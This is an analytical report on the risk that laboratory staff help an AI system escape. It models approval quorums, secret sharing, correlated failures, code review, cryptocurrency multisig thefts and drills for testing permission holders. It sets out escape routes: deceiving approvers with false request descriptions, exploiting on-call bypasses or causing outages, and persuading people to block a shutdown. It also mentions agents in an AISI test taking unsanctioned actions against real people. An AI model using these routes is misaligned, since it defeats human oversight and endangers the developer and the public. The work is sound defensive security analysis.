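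When k is 2, it is quicker to add the chance that nobody complies to the chance that exactly one person does, then subtract the total from 1. With ten people and p at 1%, those chances are 90.438% and 9.135%, so the chance that at least two people comply is about 0.43%.

The table also gives results for 5% (the middle rate for a routine message from a human) and 15% (the adjusted rate for one from an AI system).

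| Who must comply | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 2.3% |
| Any 2 of 10 | 0.43% | 8.6% | 46% |
| Any 2 of 100 | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Any 4 of 100 | 1.8% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| One from each of four groups of 25 | 0.24% | 27% | 93% |

Requiring two people to approve an action adds little protection if any two of a hundred people can do it. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, and it takes only one of those pairs to let the system escape. Companies have ordinary reasons to add approvers, since people go on holiday, work at night and dislike waiting for a signature.

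It also matters whether the eligible people form a single pool. At p = 1%, a rule that accepts any four of 100 people carries a 1.8% risk. If the developer divides the same people into four groups of 25 and requires one person from each, the risk is (1 − 0.99^25)^4, or 0.24%. The pool contains about 3.9 million possible sets of four, but only 390,625 of them have one member from every group. (Compartments that each hold a full copy of the weights have the opposite effect, because there a failure in any one group is enough.)

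Quorums are most effective against people who knowingly help an AI escape, because two people are much less likely to do so independently than one. At the adjusted rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance that at least one of 20 people knowingly helps within five years is 2%, while the chance that at least two do is 0.02%. The second figure is probably too low, because people who betray a trust sometimes bring in friends or relatives, as in Herbig's espionage records.

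Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. An employee would need a coworker's approval to get temporary access, as under Anthropic's own access controls. Anthropic says that major technology companies already do this and that even young AI labs could.

The post sets no limit on how many coworkers may approve a request, although the protection depends heavily on that number. If 25 engineers can all approve one another's requests, any two of them are enough to let the system escape, and the risk at p = 1% is 2.6%. If 20 of them can only make requests and the other five can only approve them, as in the earlier example, the risk is 0.89%.

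### Splitting a key

If software enforces a two-person rule by checking for two approvals, a person who administers the software may be able to switch off the check and act alone.

Mathematics can enforce a quorum more strictly. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to split a secret, such as the key to a set of encrypted weights, into n pieces so that any k pieces are enough to recover it and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

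Shamir introduced the problem with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would carry 252 keys, one for every group of five among the other ten.

Shamir's solution uses points on a curve. For a 2-of-n rule, the curve is a straight line, and the secret is the line's height at zero. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. The first three people get the heights at one, two and three, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One person can't, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero. A k-of-n rule uses a curve that takes k points to determine. The real scheme replaces ordinary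 arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with too few points.

Secret sharing protects the key only while it is in pieces. Once enough people have combined their pieces on a computer, anyone who controls that computer can copy the whole key. A running model also needs its weights in usable form, so secret sharing suits backups and other stored copies better than the copy that staff use every day. It also doesn't help if the AI system has deceived enough of the people who hold pieces, because they can still combine them to recover the key.

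Requiring k of n people to take part in an action also lets any n − k + 1 of them block it by refusing. This is useful for preventing a release of weights but dangerous when a system needs to be shut down. If a shutdown needs three of five people, the system can stay on by persuading three of them to refuse, whereas it would have to persuade all five if any one of them could shut it down.

### When one cause fools both people

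The figures so far assume that people decide independently. Reliability engineers have a simple correction for shared causes. Suppose that a fraction b of each person's failures comes from a cause that always affects both people, such as a falsified screen, and that the rest are independent. The chance that both comply is then:

P(both) = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 1% and b is 10%, the shared part contributes 0.1% and the independent part 0.0081%. The total, 0.108%, is nearly eleven times the 0.01% for two independent people.

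Adding a third person hardly helps if the shared cause affects all three. The risk falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas with full independence it would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%. The risk can't go below bp, however many signatures a developer requires.

Shared causes raise the risk by a larger factor when p is smaller. At p = 15%, a b of 10% raises the risk from 2.3% to 3.3%. At p = 0.1%, which is the chance that one person knowingly helps over five years, the same b raises the risk about a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000.

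The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* by Swain and Guttmann (1983), written for nuclear power plants, sets out a method for estimating how often people make mistakes, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). One part of the method is a similar correction for dependence, which starts from the chance that a second person fails once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write the correction's five equations as one:

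P(second fails, given that the first has) = a + (1 − a) × p

The degree of dependence, a, runs from zero, where the first failure makes no difference, to 100%, where the second is certain.

| Dependence | a | Second complies if first has (p = 1%) | Both comply (p = 1%) | Both comply (p = 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Low | 5% | 6.0% | 0.06% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 15.1% | 0.15% | 4.1% |
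| High | 50% | 50.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 1% | 15% |

These levels look more precise than they are. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators running a simulated nuclear plant, range from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about a second person. Still, they provide no evidence that 5% is typical.

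### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Better evidence comes from hospitals, where rules often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in simulated medication rounds with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs who checked separately, without telling each other what to expect, caught 77.7%.

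That is an improvement, but a smaller one than two independent checks would give. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors, so two independent nurses would have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, almost exactly what the handbook's equation for high dependence predicts. One cause was *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when somebody else shares the task. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and for them the second check brought no significant benefit.

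In everyday practice, the second check is usually weaker still. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an earlier study that observed nurses giving over 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93% of them, the nurses shared information as they went, and the checks had no detectable effect on errors. Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients.

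One reason is that the rule requires a signature, and staff can sign without checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in rechecking an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer who has approved the same system's access request every day for a month might reason the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, also cite as reasons interruptions, heavy workloads and the difficulty of finding a second nurse, and say that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

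Some evidence supports double-checking. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found three good ones. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double checks don't work. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites studies in which second checkers caught 58% and 95% of errors. In another, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient cases with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. This suggests that an approver needs a specific question to answer.

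Nurses check for honest mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide. An AI system could write its request to get past the second checker, so an approver at an AI company might do worse than these nurses.

### Reviewing code

Code review is closer to what permission holders at an AI company do. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 volunteers, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws (*Less is More*, 2022). One flaw leaked private data through an error message, and the other used an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Among reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Among reviewers told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no further difference.

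These results imply that code review is a weak second check. Suppose an engineer has a 15% chance of submitting an AI system's flawed code without noticing the flaw. A reviewer who misses such flaws 79% to 97% of the time lowers the risk only to between 12% and 15%. A reviewer who is looking for security problems lowers it to between 6% and 8%. The flaws in the experiment resembled ordinary programming mistakes, and a deliberately hidden one would presumably be harder to find.

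The review also has to happen, and the reviewer has to be someone other than the person who asked for the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. In projects that also received human-written changes, AI-written ones were slightly more likely to be reviewed (71% against 65%), but the reviewers were often AI agents too. Only 8% of the reviewed AI-written changes had purely human reviewers, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

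*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found that for 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Under a two-person rule, the developer who asked for the code counts as the first person, so those AI-written changes had no second person.

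Other findings are more encouraging. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of accepted AI-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect more careful review or more mistakes to fix. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some trends reverse depending on whether the developer who called the agent counts as an independent reviewer. That developer shouldn't count when estimating the risk of escape, because the system has already had the chance to deceive them.

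All of these projects are public, and a leading AI developer probably reviews changes to its most sensitive code more strictly. But without measurements from inside such a company, it is unsafe to assume that a second reviewer is independent.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

Under the US military's two-person rule, two authorised people must be present throughout the task, and each must know it well enough to recognise when the other takes a wrong or unauthorised step. Bunn (2004) notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Russia's nuclear guard forces use three people.

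No public data show how often one person has stopped the other under the two-person rule, so the rule's long use is weak evidence of how well it works. Several checks can fail in a row, even with nuclear weapons. In August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several teams should have inspected the missiles before take-off, but each relied on the previous one. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were missing from storage.

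### Cryptocurrency thefts from several signers

Cryptocurrency companies often protect large sums with quorums enforced by cryptography, so that a payment goes through only if enough key holders sign it. Thefts of these sums are public, so they provide a record of how quorums fail against a determined manipulator.

| Theft | Signatures required | Approximate loss | Why the signers failed together |
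|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | $600 million | One company controlled four keys and could still use a fifth |
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6, including one from an outside firm | $230 million | Signers approved a payment that differed from what they saw |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | $50 million | Three signers' computers showed them a false transaction |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Several | $1.5 billion | Signers relied on the same falsified web page |

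Ronin, a network built for an online game, seemed to require signatures from five separate parties. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine signing computers. During a busy period in late 2021, another organisation let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody withdrew the permission when the arrangement ended. The thieves therefore needed to break into only one company to get five signatures. If the nine parties had been independent, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a successful attack would have been about one in 80 million.

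The signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, were different people with separate keys, but they all saw what looked like a routine transfer because the attackers had altered the page that described it. The extra signatures added no protection, since every signer relied on the same false description. A signature from an outside firm also failed to protect WazirX, an Indian exchange, and the two companies later disagreed about whose systems were at fault.

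These cases can't provide a value for b, because nobody knows how many thefts a second signer prevented. They do suggest that determined attackers look for a cause of failure that all the signers share. An AI system that prepares both a request and its description would be in a similar position to the thieves who altered Bybit's page.

### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear plants. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could make the plants less safe. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave three reasons. A new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and one such guard could defeat the rest. Guards might try less hard because they expect others to act, as the nurses did. An organisation that feels safer might also take more risks.

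Bunn describes the model Sagan used for the second reason, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, four stop 76% and five stop 56%. With six guards, nobody makes any effort and every attack succeeds.

Bunn agreed that guards affect one another but objected that the collapse comes from an assumption for which there was no public data. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and protection declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Guards may also fight harder when they think they can win. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule,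 and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected more broadly that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and that a risk-informed approach was more appropriate. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three reasons. In the simulation, adding guards could backfire because of insiders, and reduced effort made that problem worse, but overconfidence alone didn't reduce security. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent but can't measure how strong the effects are at a real site.

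The worry about insiders has some support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. But without knowing what share of the staff were guards, we can't tell whether they were more likely to steal than other employees. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

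For an AI developer, whether an extra person adds risk depends on what that person can do. A new guard with a master key could let the system out, so the basic formula applies and Sagan is right to worry. A new approver whose signature is required as well as the others' can't release anything alone, but Sagan's second reason still applies. If approvers catch bad requests at the rates in his model, a second approver raises the share caught from 75% to 84%, and a third slightly lowers it. Two people who know they are responsible may therefore protect the weights better than five who each assume somebody else has read the request.

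### Choosing the second person

A short list of approvers lowers the risk, and preventing engineers from trying one approver after another lowers it further. With 20 engineers and five approvers at p = 1%, the risk is 0.89% if a deceived engineer can try every approver until one agrees. It falls to about 0.18% if software assigns one approver at random, and a refusal ends the attempt and alerts the security team. The developer must also keep the number of requests low enough for a few approvers to read them all, or the approvers will start signing from habit.

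Approvers should come from a different team from the person making the request. People who share a deadline, a manager and a chat channel are likely to hear the same story from the system and want the same thing. An approver also shouldn't work for the requester, because subordinates may be reluctant to object, as junior nurses are to challenge senior ones. If the system needs one person from each of two teams, it has to find a story that convinces both, and it can't recruit them both from the more credulous team.

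Each approver also needs an independent way to check what they are approving. The Bybit signers would have needed to see what they were authorising, on a device that the attackers couldn't alter. An approver at an AI company could similarly check the code that will run and the address it will send data to, without relying on the requester's summary. The studies of nurses and code reviewers suggest asking the approver a narrow question, such as whether the change would let any data leave the protected network.

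Above all, no approver should rely on the AI system's account of its request. If an engineer and an approver both believe the same false explanation from the system, b is close to 100%, so with p at 15%, the risk under a two-person rule is still nearly 15%, as if there were no second person. Having another AI model review the request may help, but models with similar training could miss the same flaw, and the first system might persuade the second. A developer can reduce that danger by letting an AI reviewer block a request but not counting its approval as one of the two required.

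## A worked estimate for one laboratory, and how to test it

This example combines the rates and corrections for an imaginary laboratory with 2,000 people who talk to its newest AI system, 200 who can approve changes to code or networks, and 30 who can copy the model's weights. We want to estimate the chance that at least one of them lets the system out within a year if the system makes a determined attempt.

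### Counting each person once

The lists add up to 2,230 names, but they overlap. Suppose that everyone who can copy weights can also approve changes, and that everyone with either permission also talks to the system. Then 1,800 people only talk to it, 170 can also approve changes, and 30 can do all three. An engineer who could release the system in two ways is still one person to deceive or persuade, so we count each person once. In total, 200 people could release it.

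The other 1,800 might pass on the system's messages or report them, but the estimate ignores both effects.

Assume that any of the 200 can release the system alone, by approving one change or running one script. This is pessimistic, because many approvals at a real laboratory would not give the system a way out. Assume that the system approaches these people one at a time, once each, and that the first report ends the attempt. This is optimistic, because a system could message everybody at once.

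### Rates for each kind of help

The next table applies the AI multipliers to the low, middle and high human rates from the earlier ranges. It splits the rate for knowing help equally between persuaded and recruited help.

| Kind of help | Human rate (low, middle, high) | Multiplier | Adjusted rate (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting, per attempt | 1%, 5%, 20% | 3 (1 for the high rate) | 3%, 15%, 20% |
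| Persuaded, per year | 1 in 2 million, 1 in 200,000, 1 in 8,000 | 30 | 1 in 67,000, 1 in 6,700, 1 in 270 |
| Recruited, per year | 1 in 2 million, 1 in 200,000, 1 in 8,000 | 10 | 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 800 |

The high rate for unwitting help gets no multiplier because it already reflects a well-chosen story. Elsewhere the multiplier stays at its middle value, even in the high case, because setting both the human rate and the multiplier to their extremes would describe a laboratory that is unlucky in both respects. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of a similar effect, in which combining several cautious upper bounds gives a result more pessimistic than any of them was meant to be.

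### The chance over a year

The 10% reporting rate r is close to the 9.4% measured at the logistics and finance company. At the middle rate, each approach has a 15% chance of success and a 10% chance of a report, so the probability that the system succeeds before it is reported is 15 ÷ (15 + 10), or 60%.

The expected number of people who knowingly help the system escape in a year is 200 ÷ 6,700 for persuasion plus 200 ÷ 20,000 for recruitment, or about 0.04. If nobody reports the system, the chance that at least one person knowingly helps is 1 − exp(−0.04), or 3.9%.

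| Kind of help | Nobody reports (low, middle, high) | First report ends the attempt (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | 99.8%, over 99.9%, over 99.9% | 23%, 60%, 67% |
| Persuaded | 0.3%, 3.0%, 53% | 0.015%, 0.15%, 3.6% |
| Recruited | 0.1%, 1.0%, 22% | 0.005%, 0.05%, 1.2% |
| Any of these | 99.8%, over 99.9%, over 99.9% | 23%, 60%, 67% |

Reporting makes the most difference to the estimate for knowing help, because a system that openly asked to be freed would encounter many people who would report it for each one who would agree. But a patient system would sound people out before asking, so the true figure probably lies between the two columns.

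The three rates for unwitting help also allow for a shared cause, since the laboratory faces one of them without knowing which. If they are equally likely, the risk is the average of 23%, 60% and 67%, or about 50%.

So the laboratory's estimate is about 50%, and almost all of it comes from people who don't know what they are doing.

### Four changes to the access rules

The next table shows the risk recomputed for four changes. The figures for deception are still based on the first report ending the attempt. The last column shows the risk from knowing help at the middle rate if nobody reports and people decide independently.

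| Who can release the system | Deception (low, middle, high) | Knowing help |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 200 | 23%, 60%, 67% | 3.9% |
| Any 1 of 100 | 23%, 60%, 67% | 2.0% |
| Any 1 of 200, with access that expires | 1.5%, 7.0%, 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Any 2 of 200 | 19%, 51%, 57% | 0.08% |
| 2 of 6, one from each of two teams of three | 3.0%, 19%, 27% | under 0.001% |

Halving the number of permission holders barely reduces the risk from deception. At the middle rate, a quarter of approaches end the race, so it lasts about four approaches on average and the system rarely reaches the 100th person.

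The row for expiring access assumes that ten of the 200 have live permissions at any moment and that the system can't tell which. A request then succeeds 5% as often, which lowers the chance per approach from 15% to 0.75%, while people report as often as before. If the system can tell which ten have access, it can approach them, and the risk is 57%. The benefit depends on hiding the list of live permissions from the system, which short sessions alone don't do. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but a deceived engineer would log in again.

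Under the 2-of-200 rule, the system has to win the race twice. Its chance would be 60% × 60%, or 36%, if people decided independently, but a story that has fooled one person is more likely to fool the next. At the high level of dependence that matched the paired nurses, the second person complies 57.5% of the time, and the risk is 51%. If the 30 people who can copy weights can still do so alone, the risk returns to 60%.

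The 2-of-6 rule limits the system to three people on each team. The system's chance of getting help from the first team is 35%. The table assumes moderate dependence between the teams, a judgement based on their having different managers and checking requests separately. With high dependence the risk would be 29% instead of 19%, and with none it would be 12%. Most of the improvement over the 2-of-200 rule therefore comes from giving the system fewer people to try.

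The least reliable figures in the table are the low risks of knowing help under both two-person rules. If one helper in ten could bring in a willing colleague, the risk under the 2-of-200 rule would be about 0.5%, six times the figure shown.

### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the middle estimate of 60%, the next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Risk |
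|---|---|---|
| Number of permission holders | 100 or 400 | 60% either way |
| Multiplier for a routine message | 1 or 5 | 33% or 71% |
| Compliance rate after the multiplier | 3% or 20% | 23% or 67% |
| Reporting rate | 22% or 5% | 41% or 75% |
| Live conversation instead of a message | 40% compliance | 80% |
| Reports arrive too late to stop anyone | | over 99.9% |
| A deceived person can't release the system | | 0.2% to 3.9% |

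Whether a deceived person can release the system matters far more than anything else. Ruling that out lowers the risk by a factor of 15 to 300, depending on how many people report the system's appeals. The laboratory can check whether a deceived person could release the system by examining its own permissions, without knowing anything about psychology.

Once deceiving people is no longer enough for the system to escape, the main uncertainty is how often people would knowingly help it. If nobody reports the system, the low and high rates of such help give escape risks of 0.4% and 63%. The number of people with access also matters again, except near the top of that range.

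### Drills that follow a request all the way

The laboratory can check much of this with authorised drills. An ordinary phishing simulation stops when someone clicks or types a password, so it doesn't test whether the rest of the approval process would have caught the mistake. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* notes that social-engineering tests can examine procedures as well as people.

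A full drill might begin with a message asking an engineer to approve a network change for a backup, sent in the channel where the model normally works. The engineer submits the change to the real approval queue. Testers have already replaced the weights with a dummy file and the outside address with a server they control. They record who questioned the request, who approved it, and whether any software blocked it. NIST says that testers can design an intrusion test to stop just before an action would cause damage. It also suggests using a copy of a system when testing the real one is too risky, but warns that differences between the two can hide weaknesses.

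The dummy file avoids a problem that Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm describe in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*. Simulations seldom ask staff to switch off or bypass a security measure, because anyone who complied would create a real risk. The results therefore show little about how staff respond to such requests, which are the ones an AI developer most needs to test.

Volkamer and colleagues also point out that organisations often loosen their email filters so that the test messages arrive. This lets in real attacks and measures how staff respond to messages they might otherwise never have seen. In a drill for AI escape, the usual controls should stay on, and any request a filter blocks should count as a failed attempt. Testers should also fix the wording of every request in advance. Letting a model improvise would be more realistic, but the agents in AISI's July 2026 test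 took unsanctioned actions against real people.

*Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the University of Bath, recommends asking few questions, testing as many people as possible and changing only one feature of a message at a time. For example, testers comparing new and experienced staff should choose groups that are otherwise alike and send both the same message over the same period.

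Someone who did nothing in response to the request may have spotted the trick, but Volkamer and colleagues note that such a person may also have been on holiday, too busy, or warned by a colleague. Testers should record who saw the request and calculate p from only those people. They should separately count those who reported it, those who asked about it, and those who complied and then admitted it.

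### Testing pairs and timing reports

To measure shared failures, the laboratory needs to tell the same story to an engineer and an approver who work together as usual. NPSA, however, advises against sending the same message to many people who work close together, because their responses will depend on how many of them received it. That is good advice for measuring one person's compliance rate.

The test should measure how often the approver complies when the engineer already has. If each person complies 15% of the time, it would take 400 trials to produce about 60 such cases. Having a tester play the deceived engineer would require fewer trials, because every trial would test an approver. If 33 of 60 approvers signed, the estimate would be 55%, with a plausible range of 42% to 67%. That would rule out the possibility that approvers comply independently of engineers, in which case only about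 nine would sign. The drawback is that a tester may sound less sincere than an engineer who believes the story.

Because the sensitivity table shows that timing matters, testers should send one story to a whole group at once and record when someone first complies, when someone first reports it, and when the security team closes the path. If the report takes 10 minutes, the team's response takes another 50, and copying the weights takes three hours, the team stops the copy before it finishes. The same report would come too late to stop a permission that takes effect in seconds.

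Automatic alarms need the same test. Anthropic's February report describes an AI supervisor that checked samples of what the company's coding agents did and raised around 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The supervisor caught 91% of a set of artificial attacks, but a drill would also show how long a genuine alarm waits for review.

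The laboratory can also use drills to raise r. Lain and colleagues found that people who learned they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than people who got no such feedback.

### Consent, punishment and privacy

Drills deceive the people they test. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises consulting the human resources department before running one and says that punishing people for clicking on a test message starts to resemble entrapment. People who fear for their jobs also hide their mistakes, which lowers the reporting rate that the laboratory depends on.

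Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, asked 793 people to judge an imaginary company's plan for a phishing simulation. People found the plan more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if those who clicked faced an interview or dismissal. None of these conditions significantly changed how likely people said they would be to click on purpose. Real drills have also caused anger. Tribune Publishing, a US newspaper company, sent staff fake promises of bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and pay cuts, and the public backlash damaged its reputation.

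The laboratory could get consent and still keep the timing of drills secret by asking people, when they receive a permission, to agree to unannounced drills over the next year. Knowing about the drills might make them more careful, so the measured rate could be a little low. In some countries the law requires more than consent. Volkamer and colleagues note that German employers must consult the works council, which represents employees, before covertly assessing staff.

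They also describe campaigns that organisations cut short because the helpdesk couldn't cope with the questions. Some employees who fall for a message assume it was a test and their failure is already on record, so they report nothing. The laboratory should therefore ask staff to report every suspicious request, even those they believe are drills, and have enough people ready to answer.

The damage drills do to trust is less certain than critics suggest. CREST observes that researchers had not directly tested some of their claims, and that the effect may depend on whether an organisation uses the results for feedback, training or punishment.

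NIST says that results should improve the organisation's security and not single out individuals. An AI laboratory has another reason to follow this advice, because a manipulator with a list of who complied and who reported would know whom to approach and whom to avoid. The laboratory should therefore keep individual results off any system that its models can read.

### What a perfect result proves

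Suppose the laboratory runs 60 trials and nobody complies. If the true compliance rate is p, the chance of 60 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5%, so the result rules out only compliance rates above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The *rule of three* simplifies this calculation. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n, or 5% for 60 trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if nobody complies, or about 4,700 if one person does.

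*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. The absence of deaths so far doesn't mean the operation is safe, and the same caution applies to drills. If p were 5% and nobody reported the system, it would almost certainly find a helper among 200 people. Even if p were 0.1%, its chance of finding one would be 18%.

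The 3,000 trials also have to be independent. Testing each of the 200 permission holders 15 times gives the right total, but one person's results are correlated because some people are consistently more careful than others. If that correlation is 0.06, the value that fitted the phishing data, the trials are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 0.2%. If all the trials used the same story, the bound applies only to that story.

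The upper bound isn't a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and they recommend starting from all the available information instead. Starting with no information doesn't settle the estimate, because ignorance can be represented in more than one way. After 60 refusals, two common ways give average rates of 1.6% and 0.8%.

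The laboratory already has some information from its three possible rates. If the rate is 15%, it should expect nine of 60 people to comply, and if the rate is 3%, about two. Sixty refusals would make the middle and high rates very unlikely and lower the estimate from about 50% to 23% or less. A small drill can therefore be worth running even though it can't prove that the rate is tiny.

Drills can't do the same for knowing help, because a laboratory can't ethically offer its staff serious bribes or blackmail them to see what happens. Without drills, a laboratory with 200 permission holders would have to go 75 years without a case to show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000 per person per year.

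### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

The most common error is probably forgetting a group of people who have access. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, left out its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the biological-weapon filters there also switched off logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

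Staff at cloud companies are also easy to miss, but they belong in the estimate if they can release the system, whatever a policy calls them. If the imaginary laboratory adopted the 2-of-6 rule but overlooked ten technicians who could each copy the weights alone, the risk from deception would be at least 57% instead of 19%. Listing people by the permissions the machines enforce is safer than listing them by job title. NCSC recommends reviewing privileges regularly and removing them from people who have left or changed roles.

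Mixing up rates per attempt, per day and per year can produce absurd results. If someone treats the yearly rate of 1 in 5,000 as a daily one and multiplies it by 250 working days, the expected number of knowing helpers among 200 people rises from 0.04 to 10, and the risk rises from 3.9% to near certainty. Treating a 5% chance per message as a 5% chance per year understates the risk, because the system might message the same person every week. Writing the unit beside every rate prevents both mistakes.

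An estimate that falls steeply with each added signature is almost certainly based on the assumption that the signers' decisions are independent. Before accepting a figure below about one in 10,000, the laboratory should check whether the signers share a screen, a manager or a deadline.

Finally, the estimate may be based on a rule that people don't follow. Anthropic's February report says that most users let its coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. When people did review commands, their review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because they almost never saw anything malicious.

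Emergency procedures often explicitly allow staff to bypass the two-person rule. If 12 engineers take turns on call over the year, and each can skip the second signature during an outage, the system can wait for an outage or cause one. Its chance of deceiving one of the 12 before anybody reports it is then 58%, almost as high as without the rule. At least one drill should therefore take place at night and simulate an outage in which the engineer receives a request and is told there is no time to find a second approver.
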